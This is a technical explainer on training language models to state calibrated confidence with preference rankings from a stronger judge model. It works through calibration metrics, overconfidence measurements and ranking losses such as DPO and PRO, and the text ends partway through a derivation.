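# Training calibrated verbal confidence with preference rankings from a stronger judge

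## Stated confidence, calibration and the training set-up

A language model can attach a statement of certainty to its answer, such as "I am 90% sure" or "probably". The statement helps a reader only if it matches how often the model is right. One proposed way to train for that match uses preference rankings. A stronger model ranks several of a weaker model's answers from best to worst, and training then makes the weaker model more likely to give answers like those at the top. AI developers already use such rankings to make models more helpful. It is much less clear whether rankings can teach a model to state accurate probabilities, since they contain no probabilities. Few experiments have used rankings from a stronger model to train stated confidence, so most of the evidence comes from closely related methods.

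### One round of training

The weaker model is the student and the stronger model is the judge. Suppose the student is asked which chemical element has atomic number 74. The correct answer is tungsten. The student answers four times, and because it picks its words partly at random, the answers differ: "tungsten, 90%", "tungsten, 60%", "tantalum, 40%" and "tantalum, 90%". The judge reads all four, and a sensible ranking would put the confident correct answer first, followed by the hesitant correct answer, the hesitant wrong answer and the confident wrong answer.

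Any two of these answers, with the better one marked, form a preference pair, so this one question yields six pairs. Training on the pairs lowers a ranking loss, a number that depends only on how the judge ordered the answers. As the loss falls, "tungsten, 90%" becomes more likely relative to "tantalum, 90%". The procedure repeats this for many questions and can then sample new answers from the updated student. The judge never supplies the percentage that the student should have written.

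A short instruction is enough to get a model to state its confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions and asked for an answer letter and a confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. The prompt explained that 100 means complete certainty, 50 a coin flip and 25 a random guess among the four options.

### Stated confidence and token probability

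A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The token probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities the model assigned to each token in it. Stated confidence is what the model writes about its own certainty, and it can differ from the token probability. The student might give "tungsten" a token probability of 0.55 but write "tungsten" followed by "90%".

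A stated confidence such as "90%" is text that the student writes with some probability. A ranking loss acts on token probabilities, so it can change stated confidence only by making the student more or less likely to write particular numbers or phrases.

Lin and colleagues showed in 2022 that fine-tuning can teach a model to write a probability that tracks its accuracy, as Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense recount in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026). Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that, in models already trained to follow instructions, written probabilities were better calibrated than token probabilities. Because users and programs that act on a model's output usually receive only the text, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense call on researchers to evaluate stated confidence in its own right in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*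 (2026).

### Calibration, discrimination and how to score them

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct at that confidence. When a calibrated student labels answers "70%", 70% of them are right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates correct from incorrect answers, regardless of the specific numbers stated. A student that writes 20% after every correct answer and 10% after every wrong one discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated.

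The overconfidence gap is mean stated confidence minus accuracy. If a model gives ten answers, each with a stated confidence of 0.9, and six are correct, the gap is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and averages the absolute difference between mean confidence and accuracy across bins, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it. All ten answers in the example fall into one bin, so ECE is also 0.3. On a larger set the two measures can differ, because underconfidence in one bin offsets overconfidence in another in the gap but not in ECE.

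The Brier score is the mean squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. If a model states a confidence of 0.9 for each of ten answers and six are correct, each correct answer contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each wrong answer contributes 0.9² = 0.81, so the score is (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.33.

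The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Here every comparison is a tie, so AUROC is 0.5, which means that confidence does not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

Changing only the stated numbers, with the same six answers correct, separates the measures:

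| Stated confidence | Gap | ECE (ten bins) | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on all ten | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 on all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 on the six correct, 0.8 on the four wrong | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 1.0 |

Stating 0.6 for every answer achieves a perfect ECE but doesn't help a reader decide which answers to check. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense likewise object that a model can push ECE towards zero by always stating its overall accuracy. The bottom row has perfect discrimination but the worst ECE of the three. That ECE also depends on how the bins are chosen. Putting 0.8 and 0.9 in one wider bin would lower it from 0.38 to 0.26 without changing any answers.

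The Brier score has a property that ECE lacks. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning a score whose expected value is best when the stated probability equals the true one. Let q be the true chance that an answer is correct and c the confidence the student states. The expected Brier score is

q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c² = (c − q)² + q(1 − q).

The student cannot change the last term by changing c, and the squared term is zero only when c equals q. In the ten-answer case, with q = 0.6 and c = 0.9, the two terms are 0.09 and 0.24, which add up to the 0.33 above. Not every reasonable-looking score is lowest at c = q. With the absolute difference in place of the squared difference, the expected score becomes q + c(1 − 2q), which is lowest at c = 1 whenever q is above one half. A student with a 60% chance of being right would then do best by claiming certainty. Some researchers train models directly on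 proper scoring rules, which requires a number or a right-or-wrong mark, whereas a ranking loss needs only an order.

### Whose probability the student should state

The q in these formulas is the student's success rate, meaning the chance that its answer is correct given only what the student can see. This differs from the judge's certainty about the question. A strong judge may be 99% sure that element 74 is tungsten. If the student answers such questions correctly 60% of the time, its calibrated confidence is 60%. If it learned to state 99%, it would be reporting the judge's certainty instead of its own reliability, and its overconfidence gap would be 0.39. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, similarly argue that the stated figure should be the model's own chance of being right, allowing for what it does not know and its tendency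 to make mistakes.

Asking a model the same question many times gives an estimate of its success rate on that question. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, drew 50 answers per question and used the share of correct ones as the target. A rate for a single answer is harder to define, since "tantalum" is wrong however often the student writes it. The 40% confidence stated after "tantalum" can only be accurate across a large group of answers, on many questions, that look equally reliable given the information available to the student.

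A student model can contain information about its own success rate. Miao and Ungar found this in three model families of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They fitted a linear probe, a simple regression on the model's internal activations, to predict how often the model would answer each question correctly. In one model, the correlation between the probe's output and actual accuracy was 0.80, even though the prompt did not mention confidence. A second probe predicted the confidence the model would state. The two probes used almost unrelated directions in the activations, with a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 would mean the same direction.

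Miao and Ungar shifted the activations so that the stated confidence followed the accuracy probe, and ECE on a set of mathematics problems fell from 15–36 points to 3–11. This is encouraging for any training method because it suggests that, in these models, much of what training has to do is connect existing information to the stated confidence. The experiment doesn't show whether the same is true of much larger models.

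On the same problems, the token probability of the answer was far worse calibrated than stated confidence, with an ECE of 68 points or more. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense found the opposite on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They showed six instruction-tuned models an answer, asked whether it was correct and measured the token probability of "true". That probability had a lower ECE than a stated percentage in all six models. The better signal evidently depends on the task and on which tokens' probabilities are used.

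### How overconfident current models are

Developers publish little about how well calibrated their models are. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the technical reports of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The measurements have come from outside researchers.

In a preregistered study of 11 models from 2024 and 2025, Michael and colleagues found an average stated confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%. The gap depended strongly on difficulty, with models overconfident on hard question sets and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists have long known in people. In one test, the models guessed a person's age at death from sex and current age, then stated the chance that the guess was within a given number of years. The true chance came from life tables. For a margin of one year, models stated 34%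 on average, while the true chance was about 10%. As the task got harder, confidence fell much less than accuracy.

The overconfidence gap therefore depends on both the model and the questions. In ConfidenceBench, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the two lowest Brier scores, 0.103, and was underconfident in all four question categories. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) is a much harder test, and its organisers considered a question only if leading models had failed it. The wiki article *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces Scale AI's figures for February 2026, which give the same model an accuracy of 34% and a calibration error of 46 points, using a root-mean-square measure related to ECE. The contrast is probably due partly to the selection of questions that models get wrong and partly to faulty answer keys, which mark correct answers wrong and so make a model look overconfident.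 A student that is well calibrated on its training questions could look just as badly calibrated on harder ones.

Weaker models can do badly even on ordinary questions. Five of the 15 models in ConfidenceBench scored worse than 0.1875, the expected Brier score of someone who guesses at random among four options and states 25% confidence each time. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 with an accuracy of 55%. If it had stated 55% confidence in every answer, it would have scored about 0.25.

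The most recent figures come from *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), which tested flagship models from six laboratories on questions about financial documents. When given only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of 90 or more for all 123 of its answers. Its confidence averaged 98.5, but 83% of the answers were correct. Much as in the ten-answer example, there was a sizeable gap between confidence and accuracy, and confidence varied so little that it could do little to separate right answers from wrong ones. Anthropic's Fable 5 did better. Its answers at 90 or above had an average confidence of 94.5 and were right 95% of the time, although the 20 answers it placed in the eighties were right only 65% of the time.

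These numbers need some caution because the test has only 41 questions, each run three times, and the automatic grader may mislead. An audit found that it rejected some correct answers because of their format, which makes the models look more overconfident than they are. With irrelevant files added, 72% of the answers marked wrong across all six models had a stated confidence of 80 or more. Under a provisional regrading, the share fell to about half, which is still high.

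Part of the problem is that models tend to state higher confidence in an answer that appears to be their own. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense showed models a question with a proposed answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The same answer appeared in one version as the model's own earlier reply and in the other as part of the user's message. On MMLU, the researchers tested all four options for each question, so most of the answers were wrong. Averaged over six open-weight models, confidence was 18 points higher for the "own" answer when the model stated a percentage, and 27 points higher when it chose a phrase such as "very high". The gap varied widely between models. For percentages, it was under 2 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 35 points for Qwen3 30B. GPT-5.2, the only proprietary model in the study, showed a gap of 11 points for percentages and 22 for phrases.

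The researchers suggest that a model treats having produced an answer as evidence that it is correct. Simple deference to users would have had the opposite effect, making the model more confident in the user's answer. Moving the answer into the user's message reduced the error without retraining. The student in the training loop, however, states its confidence directly after its own answer, which is the condition in which these models overstated their confidence most.

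## From a stronger model's ranking to a training loss

Researchers have proposed several formulas for turning a judge's ranking into a loss. They designed these formulas to improve summaries and dialogue, and their experiments measure the general quality of answers, not stated confidence.

### Sampling and ranking the answers

The pipeline starts by sampling several answers from the student to the same prompt. In *SLiC-HF*, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) sampled eight summaries of each Reddit post from a student with 770 million parameters and had a judge with 11 billion parameters rank them. The judge preferred the trained student's summary to a human-written one for 86.2% of posts. Sampling 64 summaries per post instead of eight raised this win rate only to 86.4%.

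A ranking can only promote answers that already exist, so what the student can learn depends on the candidates. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) show this limit in *RRHF*. They used a reward model, which predicts human preferences as a single number, to rank four sampled answers and two from an existing dataset. For one student, the candidates had an average score of −1.30, and the best candidate for each prompt averaged −0.95. After training, the student's answers averaged −1.02, nearly as good as the best candidates.

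A judge can score answers one at a time or compare them in pairs. Zhao and colleagues built both kinds of judge from the same 11-billion-parameter model. The pairwise judge agreed with human raters on 73.2% of held-out comparisons and the one-at-a-time judge on 71.3%. Pairwise judging takes more computation, since eight answers form 28 pairs. Zhao and colleagues therefore ran a knockout tournament, which takes seven comparisons but leaves much of the order unknown. In *LiPO*, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024) compared all the pairs and averaged each answer's probability of winning. Sorting these averages gives a complete ranking.

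The judge can also read the whole list at once. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Nuanced Preferences*, put four answers in one prompt, gave each a letter at random and measured the probability that the judge would choose each letter.

Judges often favour an answer because of its place in the prompt. The usual remedy is to ask twice, once in each order, and average the results. If the judge gives A an 80% chance of being better when A comes first and a 40% chance when A comes second, the average is 60%. Song, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, did this when GPT-4 compared their finished models. Swapping raises the number of comparisons needed to cover every pair of eight answers from 28 to 56. It doesn't correct other biases, such as a preference for confident wording, because they affect the answer in either position.

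Liu and colleagues point out that ties between equally good answers are common in ranking data, and that most preference losses force an order on them anyway. The simplest treatment is to leave tied pairs out of the loss. If the judge's verdict changes when the answers swap places, the pair is effectively tied. With averaged probabilities, exact ties are rare, so the developer has to decide how close to 50% counts as a tie.

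Pairwise verdicts can also form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Averaging leaves all three answers tied, since each wins once and loses once. A tournament hides the cycle by producing a single winner, which depends on the first match. If A meets B first and the winner meets C, then C wins, but a different first match would give a different winner. A loss that treats pairs separately can use all three verdicts, and in DPO their effects cancel exactly at the start of training.

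The last step is to choose which comparisons enter the training set. Liu and colleagues found that DPO improved when it used every pair from a list instead of just one. Gu and colleagues used only the highest- and lowest-ranked answers for DPO, and report that adding more pairs made no significant difference in preliminary tests. The two groups used different models and tasks, so their results may not conflict.

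The choice could matter a great deal for stated confidence. In the tungsten example, the best answer was "tungsten, 90%" and the worst was "tantalum, 90%". Keeping only those two would discard both pairs that differ only in confidence: "tungsten, 90%" over "tungsten, 60%", and "tantalum, 40%" over "tantalum, 90%".

### Hinge losses

Suppose the student has written answers A, B and C to one question. Let p be an answer's length-normalised log-probability, which is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities divided by the number of tokens. The closer p is to zero, the more likely the student is to write the answer, after adjusting for length. If p is −1.2 for A, −0.8 for B and −1.0 for C, the student ranks the answers B, C, A, while the judge ranks them A, B, C.

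RRHF adds up a penalty for every pair that the student has in the wrong order:

L = Σ max(0, p(worse) − p(better)).

The student scores B 0.4 higher than A and C 0.2 higher than A, but the judge ranks A above both. The student ranks B above C, as the judge does, so that pair adds nothing to the loss. The loss is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6.

The gradient of the loss determines how each training step changes the student. Here, A is in two misordered pairs, so the gradient pushes A up by two units. It pushes B and C down by one unit each, even though the judge ranks B above C. Once all three are in the judge's order, the loss is zero and the pushing stops, however small the gaps between them.

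Yuan and colleagues add a second term that trains the student to imitate the top-ranked answer word for word. Removing the ranking term and keeping only the imitation term lowered the average reward from −1.03 to −1.14. Before training, the student gave a higher normalised probability to whichever of two answers humans preferred 45% of the time, which is worse than chance. After training, the figure was 62%, compared with 68% for the reward model that had ranked the training answers.

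SLiC-HF uses a similar penalty with a margin δ, and does not divide by length:

L = max(0, δ − log P(better) + log P(worse)).

The penalty now disappears only when the better answer leads by at least the margin δ. Zhao and colleagues set δ to 1 and added a term that keeps the student close to ordinary good summaries. With this margin, the three normalised values above give penalties of 1.4, 1.2 and 0.8, a total of 3.4. The pair B over C now adds to the total because B's lead of 0.2 is less than the margin. This pair pushes B up by one unit, which cancels the downward push from the pair A over B, so only A and C move.

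In SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration), Zhao and colleagues use "calibration" to mean that better answers have higher token probabilities. A student can meet that goal perfectly and still have poorly calibrated verbal confidence, for example by writing "90%" after answers that are right half the time.

### The Plackett-Luce list loss

Minimizing a list loss raises the probability of the judge's whole ranking. The Plackett-Luce model describes a ranking as a series of choices. The first choice picks the best answer from the full list, where each answer's probability of being picked is proportional to the exponential of its score. The next choice picks the best of the remaining answers in the same way, and so on until one answer is left.

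Preference ranking optimisation (PRO), the method of Song and colleagues, uses the student's length-normalised log-probability as the score. For the order A, B, C,

P = [e^p(A) / (e^p(A) + e^p(B) + e^p(C))] × [e^p(B) / (e^p(B) + e^p(C))].

With the values above, the first choice has probability 0.269 and the second 0.550. Their product is 0.148, and the loss is its negative logarithm, about 1.91. A student with no preference among the three would give each of the six orders a probability of 1/6, for a loss of 1.79. The student in this example has a slightly higher loss because it ranks the judge's first choice last.

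The gradient pushes A up by 0.73 and C down by 0.78. It pushes B up by only 0.05, because B should lose the first choice and win the second. This is gentler on B than RRHF and closer to the judge's order. The loss never reaches zero, so it continues to separate the answers after they are in the right order.

Like RRHF, PRO adds a term for imitating the top answer. A variant that also uses the reward model's scores penalizes answers far worse than the best more heavily than those only slightly worse.

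The same model works when the judge can identify only a winner. *STAIF* (2026) stops after the first choice and leaves the other answers unordered. In the example, the loss would then be 1.31, regardless of how the judge would order B and C. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) accounts for possible errors in the ranking by building uncertainty about the order into the loss.

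### DPO and its list version

The losses described so far act on the student's current probabilities. Direct preference optimisation acts on how much those probabilities have changed since a fixed starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began with a standard goal in reinforcement learning from human feedback: earn a high reward r without moving far from a reference model, usually the student before this training. A constant β sets the price of moving away. The best possible student, π, then has a simple form:

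π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Here y is an answer, π_ref is the reference model and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z.

Computing Z would require summing over every possible answer. But Z is the same for all answers to one prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one answer's reward from another's. The difference depends only on how far the two answers' probabilities have moved from the reference.

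Rafailov and colleagues combine this with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one answer to another is σ(difference in reward), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). The loss for one pair is

L = −log σ(β log[π(better)/π_ref(better)] − β log[π(worse)/π_ref(worse)]).

When training starts, the student equals the reference model, so both logarithms are zero and the DPO loss is −log σ(0) = 0.693 for every pair. The loss is therefore the same for A over B as for B over C, although the student already ranks B above C and RRHF's ranking loss for that pair would be zero.

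If each answer has ten tokens, the log-probabilities of the whole answers are −12 for A and −8 for B. Suppose training raises A's log-probability by 2 and lowers B's by 2. The student is now equally likely to write either answer, and the RRHF penalty for the pair would be zero. With β at 0.05, the value Liu and colleagues use, the DPO loss has only fallen to 0.598.

The gradient raises the log-probability of the better answer and lowers that of the worse one. Its strength is β times a weight, the probability of the wrong order under the implied rewards. The weight starts at 0.5 and has dropped to 0.45 in the example. It shrinks towards zero as the gap between the answers' implied rewards grows, and Rafailov and colleagues report that the student can degenerate without the weight. But the weight never reaches zero, so if the judge always orders a pair the same way, training keeps pushing the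 two probabilities apart, which can sharpen the student's distribution well beyond what the evidence supports.

Listwise DPO puts the same log-ratios into the Plackett-Luce formula. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* notes that the constant Z cancels in each successive choice, as it does for a pair. With three answers, the loss starts at ln 6, or about 1.79. *Follow the Winners* (2026) derives ordinary DPO as the two-answer case of the same family.

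The table below applies each loss to the three answers. Pairwise losses use all the pairs. A positive push makes an answer more likely. Sizes can be compared within a row but not between rows, because the DPO pushes are in units of β and act on whole answers.

| Loss | Value at the start | Push on A | Push on B | Push on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRHF hinge | 0.60 | +2 | −1 | −1 |
| Hinge with a margin of 1 | 3.40 | +2 | 0 | −2 |
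| Plackett-Luce, as in PRO | 1.91 | +0.73 | +0.05 | −0.78 |
| DPO, three pairs | 2.08 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| DPO, list version | 1.79 | +0.67 | +0.17 | −0.83 |

### Weighting pairs by rank

An order hides how large the differences are. Liu and colleagues give the example of a judge that assigns three answers the values 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01, and another three the values 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. DPO and PRO treat the two lists identically. Their own loss, LiPO-λ, borrows a method from search engines, where a mistake at the top of the results matters more than one further down. It takes the DPO loss for each pair and multiplies it by a weight:

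weight = |G(i) − G(j)| × |1/D(i) − 1/D(j)|.

The gain G(i) is 2^ψ(i) − 1, where ψ(i) is the answer's average win rate according to the judge. The discount D(i) is log(1 + rank), where rank is the answer's current position in the student's ranking.

If the judge assigns probability 1 to the order A, B, C, and each answer counts as half a win against itself, the win rates are 0.83, 0.50 and 0.17. Suppose the student's scores currently put the answers in the order B, C, A. With logarithms to base 2, the weight is 0.18 for A and B, 0.11 for B and C, and 0.09 for A and C. A and C have the largest difference in win rate but the smallest weight, because swapping them in the student's order would only move A from third place to second. Swapping A and B would move A from third place to first.

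Liu and colleagues compared the losses on the same data, using a 770-million-parameter student, an 11-billion-parameter judge and eight samples per prompt. On Reddit summaries, the judge preferred the LiPO-λ student's output to the reference summary 90.6% of the time, against 88.5% for DPO on all pairs, 88.3% for DPO's list version and 87.2% for the hinge loss. When a separate model, PaLM 2, judged the summaries, LiPO-λ won 68.3% of the time and each of the others about 67%, with uncertainties of about one point. The differences were larger in dialogue, with 47.9% for LiPO-λ, 44.8% for DPO, 43.3% for its list version and 42.1% for the hinge loss. Human raters chose the LiPO-λ summary 40% of the time, against 19% for DPO and 16% for its list version.

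Using the full list does not always beat using pairs. In Song and colleagues' experiments, which used a reward model for scoring, the result depended on where the additional answers came from. PRO scored 68.0 and DPO 64.1 when the third answer came from ChatGPT, but DPO led slightly, 59.3 to 58.7, when it came from Alpaca, a much weaker model.

When the judge supplies probabilities, LiPO-λ depends on the sizes of the win rates as well as their order, so it is not strictly a ranking loss. It can still work from an order alone. On a small set of conversations with human rankings of three answers, Liu and colleagues converted the ranks into win rates and obtained 27.1%, against 25.5% for DPO. With only 155 test prompts, that difference could easily be due to chance.

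### Matching a distribution over rankings

Gu and colleagues extend the idea in their method, Preference-Aligned Distillation. The student learns the probability the judge assigns to every possible ranking of the answers (24 rankings for four answers), rather than a single correct ranking.

The method gives each answer a reward that combines the length-normalised log-probability the judge assigns to the answer with the log-probability that the judge picks the answer's letter in the multiple-choice prompt. The second measurement gets 80% of the weight. The Plackett-Luce formula turns these rewards into a probability for each possible ordering of the answers, and does the same with the student's own log-probabilities. The loss is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two distributions, a measure of difference that is zero only when they are identical.

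Suppose the judge's scaled rewards for A, B and C are 2.2, 2.0 and 0. A single ranking would give only the order "A, B, C". The distribution gives that order 46% and "B, A, C" 38%, which shows that A and B are nearly tied and C is clearly worst. DPO would keep pushing A and B apart for as long as training lasted, whereas the distribution gives the student a target at which to stop.

Gu and colleagues tested this with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model as the judge and a 2-billion-parameter one as the student. On AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 prompts with automatic judging, the untrained student had a length-controlled win rate of 39.5%. Learning one ranking raised it to 46.1%, and learning the distribution raised it to 49.6%.

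Without the multiple-choice measurement, the same method reached only 41.6%, so how the researchers extracted the judge's preferences mattered more than whether they kept the whole distribution. Gu and colleagues call this extraction step reward calibration, and it too concerns the quality of answers, not stated confidence.

The number of possible orders grows quickly, from 24 for four answers to 40,320 for eight. Gu and colleagues therefore train in rounds of four answers. With 12 answers, three rounds took 20% less computing time than a single round and performed slightly better. A limitation that is harder to avoid is that the method needs the judge's token probabilities, which are not available for some commercial models.

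The judge's probabilities estimate whether one answer is better than another, not how often the student is right, so they are not a source of calibrated confidence. For example, the judge can assign a 99% probability to "tantalum, 40%" being a better answer than "tantalum, 90%" when both are wrong.

### What ranking gains over imitation

Training a student on a stronger model's rankings is worthwhile only if it works better than training it to copy good answers that the stronger model writes. In published comparisons it usually does, though the size of the advantage varies widely.

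*PLaD* (2024) skips the judging step and assumes that the stronger model's answer is always better than the student's. It then trains the student on these pairs of answers with a hinge loss. *PLaD* argues that a small model lacks the capacity to reproduce a large model's text exactly, and can learn more from the contrast between a better answer and its own.

| Comparison | Student / stronger model | Before training | Imitation | Ranking |
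|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, summaries | T5 770M / 11B | 45.0% | 65.4% | 86.2% |
| *PLaD*, summaries | LLaMA-2 7B / 13B | 33.4% | 37.9% | 40.5% |
| Gu and colleagues, AlpacaEval 2 | Gemma 2 2B / 9B | 39.5% | 42.9% | 43.8% (DPO), 45.9% (PRO) |
| Gu and colleagues, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 3.2 3B / 3.1 8B | 27.8% | 29.5% | 31.4% (DPO), 32.1% (PRO) |

All the figures are win rates, but the opponents and judges differ between rows, so only the differences within a row mean much. For imitation, Zhao and colleagues trained the student to copy the best of its own eight summaries, as chosen by the judge. In the other rows, the student copied the stronger model's answers.

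The largest gain, in the top row, needs the most caution because the model that ranked the training summaries also scored the results. The student may have learned to write what that model scores highly. Human ratings of 100 posts provide some reassurance, since raters chose the ranking-trained student's summary 73% of the time and the imitating student's 5% of the time. The ranking-trained summaries were about a third longer (38 words against 28), but they still did better when the researchers compared summaries of similar length.

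*PLaD* improved its student by always ranking the stronger model's output above the student's, although a reward model agreed with that ranking in only 65% of summary pairs and 54% of dialogue pairs. Reordering the pairs with the reward model helped only slightly more. A ranking loss can evidently work despite many wrong labels if the errors are not too systematic. Always preferring the stronger model would be risky for stated confidence, however, because the loss would always favour its percentage over the student's own.

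In a setup closer to common practice, Yuan and colleagues collected answers from four models, including ChatGPT, had ChatGPT score them, and trained a student called Wombat on the resulting ranking. On 80 test questions, Wombat scored 612 and a student trained to imitate ChatGPT's answers scored 574. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the ranking, because RRHF, the method used to train Wombat, also imitates the top-ranked answer, which may often have been ChatGPT's.

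Gu and colleagues measured accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems that can be scored without relying on anyone's preferences. The Gemma student solved 51.6% before training, 55.7% after imitation, 57.1% after DPO and 59.3% after learning the distribution over rankings. The Llama student solved 60.9% after imitation and 62.2% with the best ranking method. Ranking beat imitation for both students, but by less than four points.

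The choice of judge had a much larger effect than the choice of loss. When Gu and colleagues replaced the 8-billion-parameter Llama judge with the 9-billion-parameter Gemma judge, the same Llama student's win rate with DPO rose from 31.4% to 49.4%. Moving from DPO to the full distribution added about two points with either judge. A developer with limited time would do better to look for a good judge than to refine the loss.

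### Stated confidence as ordinary text

None of these losses contains a term for confidence, so a percentage counts only through the probability of its tokens. For the tungsten example,

log P("tungsten, 90%") = log P("tungsten") + log P("90%" after "tungsten").

Suppose the judge places "tungsten, 90%" above "tungsten, 60%". The first term is the same for both answers, so it cancels in the comparison and leaves only the student's tendency to write "90%" instead of "60%" after "tungsten". The pair therefore trains only the stated confidence.

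If the judge ranks "tungsten, 90%" above "tantalum, 90%", no terms cancel in the loss. Training on the pair makes "tungsten" more likely than "tantalum". It also makes "90%" more likely after "tungsten" and less likely after "tantalum", but it doesn't show the student what to write after "tantalum" instead. The student has to learn that from other pairs.

Long answers can weaken the training signal on the percentage. Suppose that after a wrong answer, the student writes "90%" with probability 0.5 and "40%" with probability 0.05, while the judge prefers "40%". The log-probabilities differ by 2.3. If the whole answer is four tokens long, the RRHF penalty is 2.3/4, or about 0.58. If 200 tokens of identical reasoning precede the percentage, the penalty is about 0.01. PRO also divides by length and has the same weakness. DPO does not divide by length, and its loss on the pair starts at 0.693 in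 both cases. But two long answers will usually differ in their reasoning too, and then the percentage makes up only a few of the hundreds of tokens whose probabilities the loss raises or lowers.

The formulas also don't use the numerical values of the stated confidences. If the student wrote "blue" and "green" in place of "90%" and "60%", every calculation would be the same. A squared error, by contrast, would penalise 65% less than 10% when the right figure is 60%. A ranking loss doesn't measure that distance, so how much training on "60%" affects "65%" depends on what the student has already learned about numbers.

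The judge can only compare confidence levels that appear in the samples. If a student always states 90 or more, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in Sánchez's test, the judge will have almost no variety to rank, however many answers the student produces. A developer could ask for a range of confidence levels or write alternative percentages into the answers, but the judge would still need a criterion for preferring one percentage to another. If its instructions mention only correctness and helpfulness, it may choose between "tungsten, 90%" and "tungsten, 60%" based on style, and the loss will train the student's stated confidence to follow that choice.

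## Whether an ordering can teach a probability

In the tungsten example, the judge ranked the four answers from confident and correct down to confident and wrong. Their Brier scores, in that order, are 0.01, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.81, so the ranking agrees with a proper scoring rule, with correctness breaking the tie in the middle. Even so, a student trained on thousands of such rankings generally won't become calibrated, because a proper scoring rule depends on how far apart the scores are, and a ranking gives only their order.

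The argument for this is derived from the formulas for the Brier score and the losses, not from experiments. It concerns a large group of answers that look equally reliable to the student, where a share q are correct. It assumes that the judge always knows whether an answer is correct, every comparison counts equally, and training continues until the loss stops falling.

### The threshold at 50%

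Suppose the student writes each answer in the group twice, once with a confidence of 70% and once with 90%. The judge ranks the version with the better Brier score first, which is the 90% version if the answer is correct and the 70% version if it is wrong. The higher-confidence version therefore ranks first in a share q of the comparisons, where q is the share of answers that are correct. It would rank first equally often if the two confidences were 70% and 71%, or 1% and 99%.

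Let q be 0.7, so that 70% is the calibrated figure. Stating 90% wins 70% of the comparisons, yet its expected Brier score is worse:

- For 90%: 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25
- For 70%: 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21

When 90% wins, its score is better by only 0.08, but when it loses, it is worse by 0.32. The ranking counts each result as one win or one loss, so the many small wins outweigh the few large losses.

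Training on these rankings favours the higher confidence whenever q is above 0.5 and the lower confidence whenever q is below 0.5. Replacing the Brier score with another doesn't help, because any sensible score rewards higher confidence in a correct answer and lower confidence in a wrong one, so it produces the same order. Once a judge reduces the Brier score to an order, the score has the same defect as the absolute difference between confidence and outcome, which rewards complete certainty whenever q is above 0.5.

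Offering more confidence levels doesn't solve the problem either. If the student writes the same answer with 50%, 70% and 90% confidence, the judge ranks 90% first when the answer is correct and 50% first when it is wrong, so the calibrated 70% never comes first. A method that uses only the top answer in each list, or only the best and worst answers, will never reward it. Neither will the terms in RRHF and PRO that train the student to imitate the top-ranked answer.

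The student can still learn something useful from these rankings. Suppose there are three equally large groups of answers, with success rates of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and the student can state only 10% or 90%. After training, it states 90% for the groups at 0.9 and 0.6 and 10% for the group at 0.3, so it has learned whether an answer is more likely right than wrong, but not by how much. Its AUROC is 0.71 and its ECE is 0.17. A student that stated each group's exact success rate would have an AUROC of 0.78 and an ECE of zero.

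The damage also depends on how well the student can separate its good answers from its bad ones. If it separates them almost perfectly, each group has a success rate close to 0 or 1, so extreme confidence is nearly correct. The threshold does the most harm on questions where the student is uncertain.

### Where each loss settles

The DPO formula shows how far training goes. Let s be the probability that the student writes the higher number after the answer, and let s₀ be the same probability in the reference model. The two versions contain the same answer, so its probability cancels. If the student chooses between only two levels, the difference in implied reward is

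d = β log[s/(1 − s)] − β log[s₀/(1 − s₀)].

The higher number wins a share q of the comparisons, so the expected loss is

−q log σ(d) − (1 − q) log σ(−d).

The derivative of this expression is σ(d) − q, which is zero when σ(d) = q, or d = log[q/(1 − q)]. Solving for s gives

s/(1 − s) = [s₀/(1 − s₀)] × [q/(1 − q)]^(1/β).

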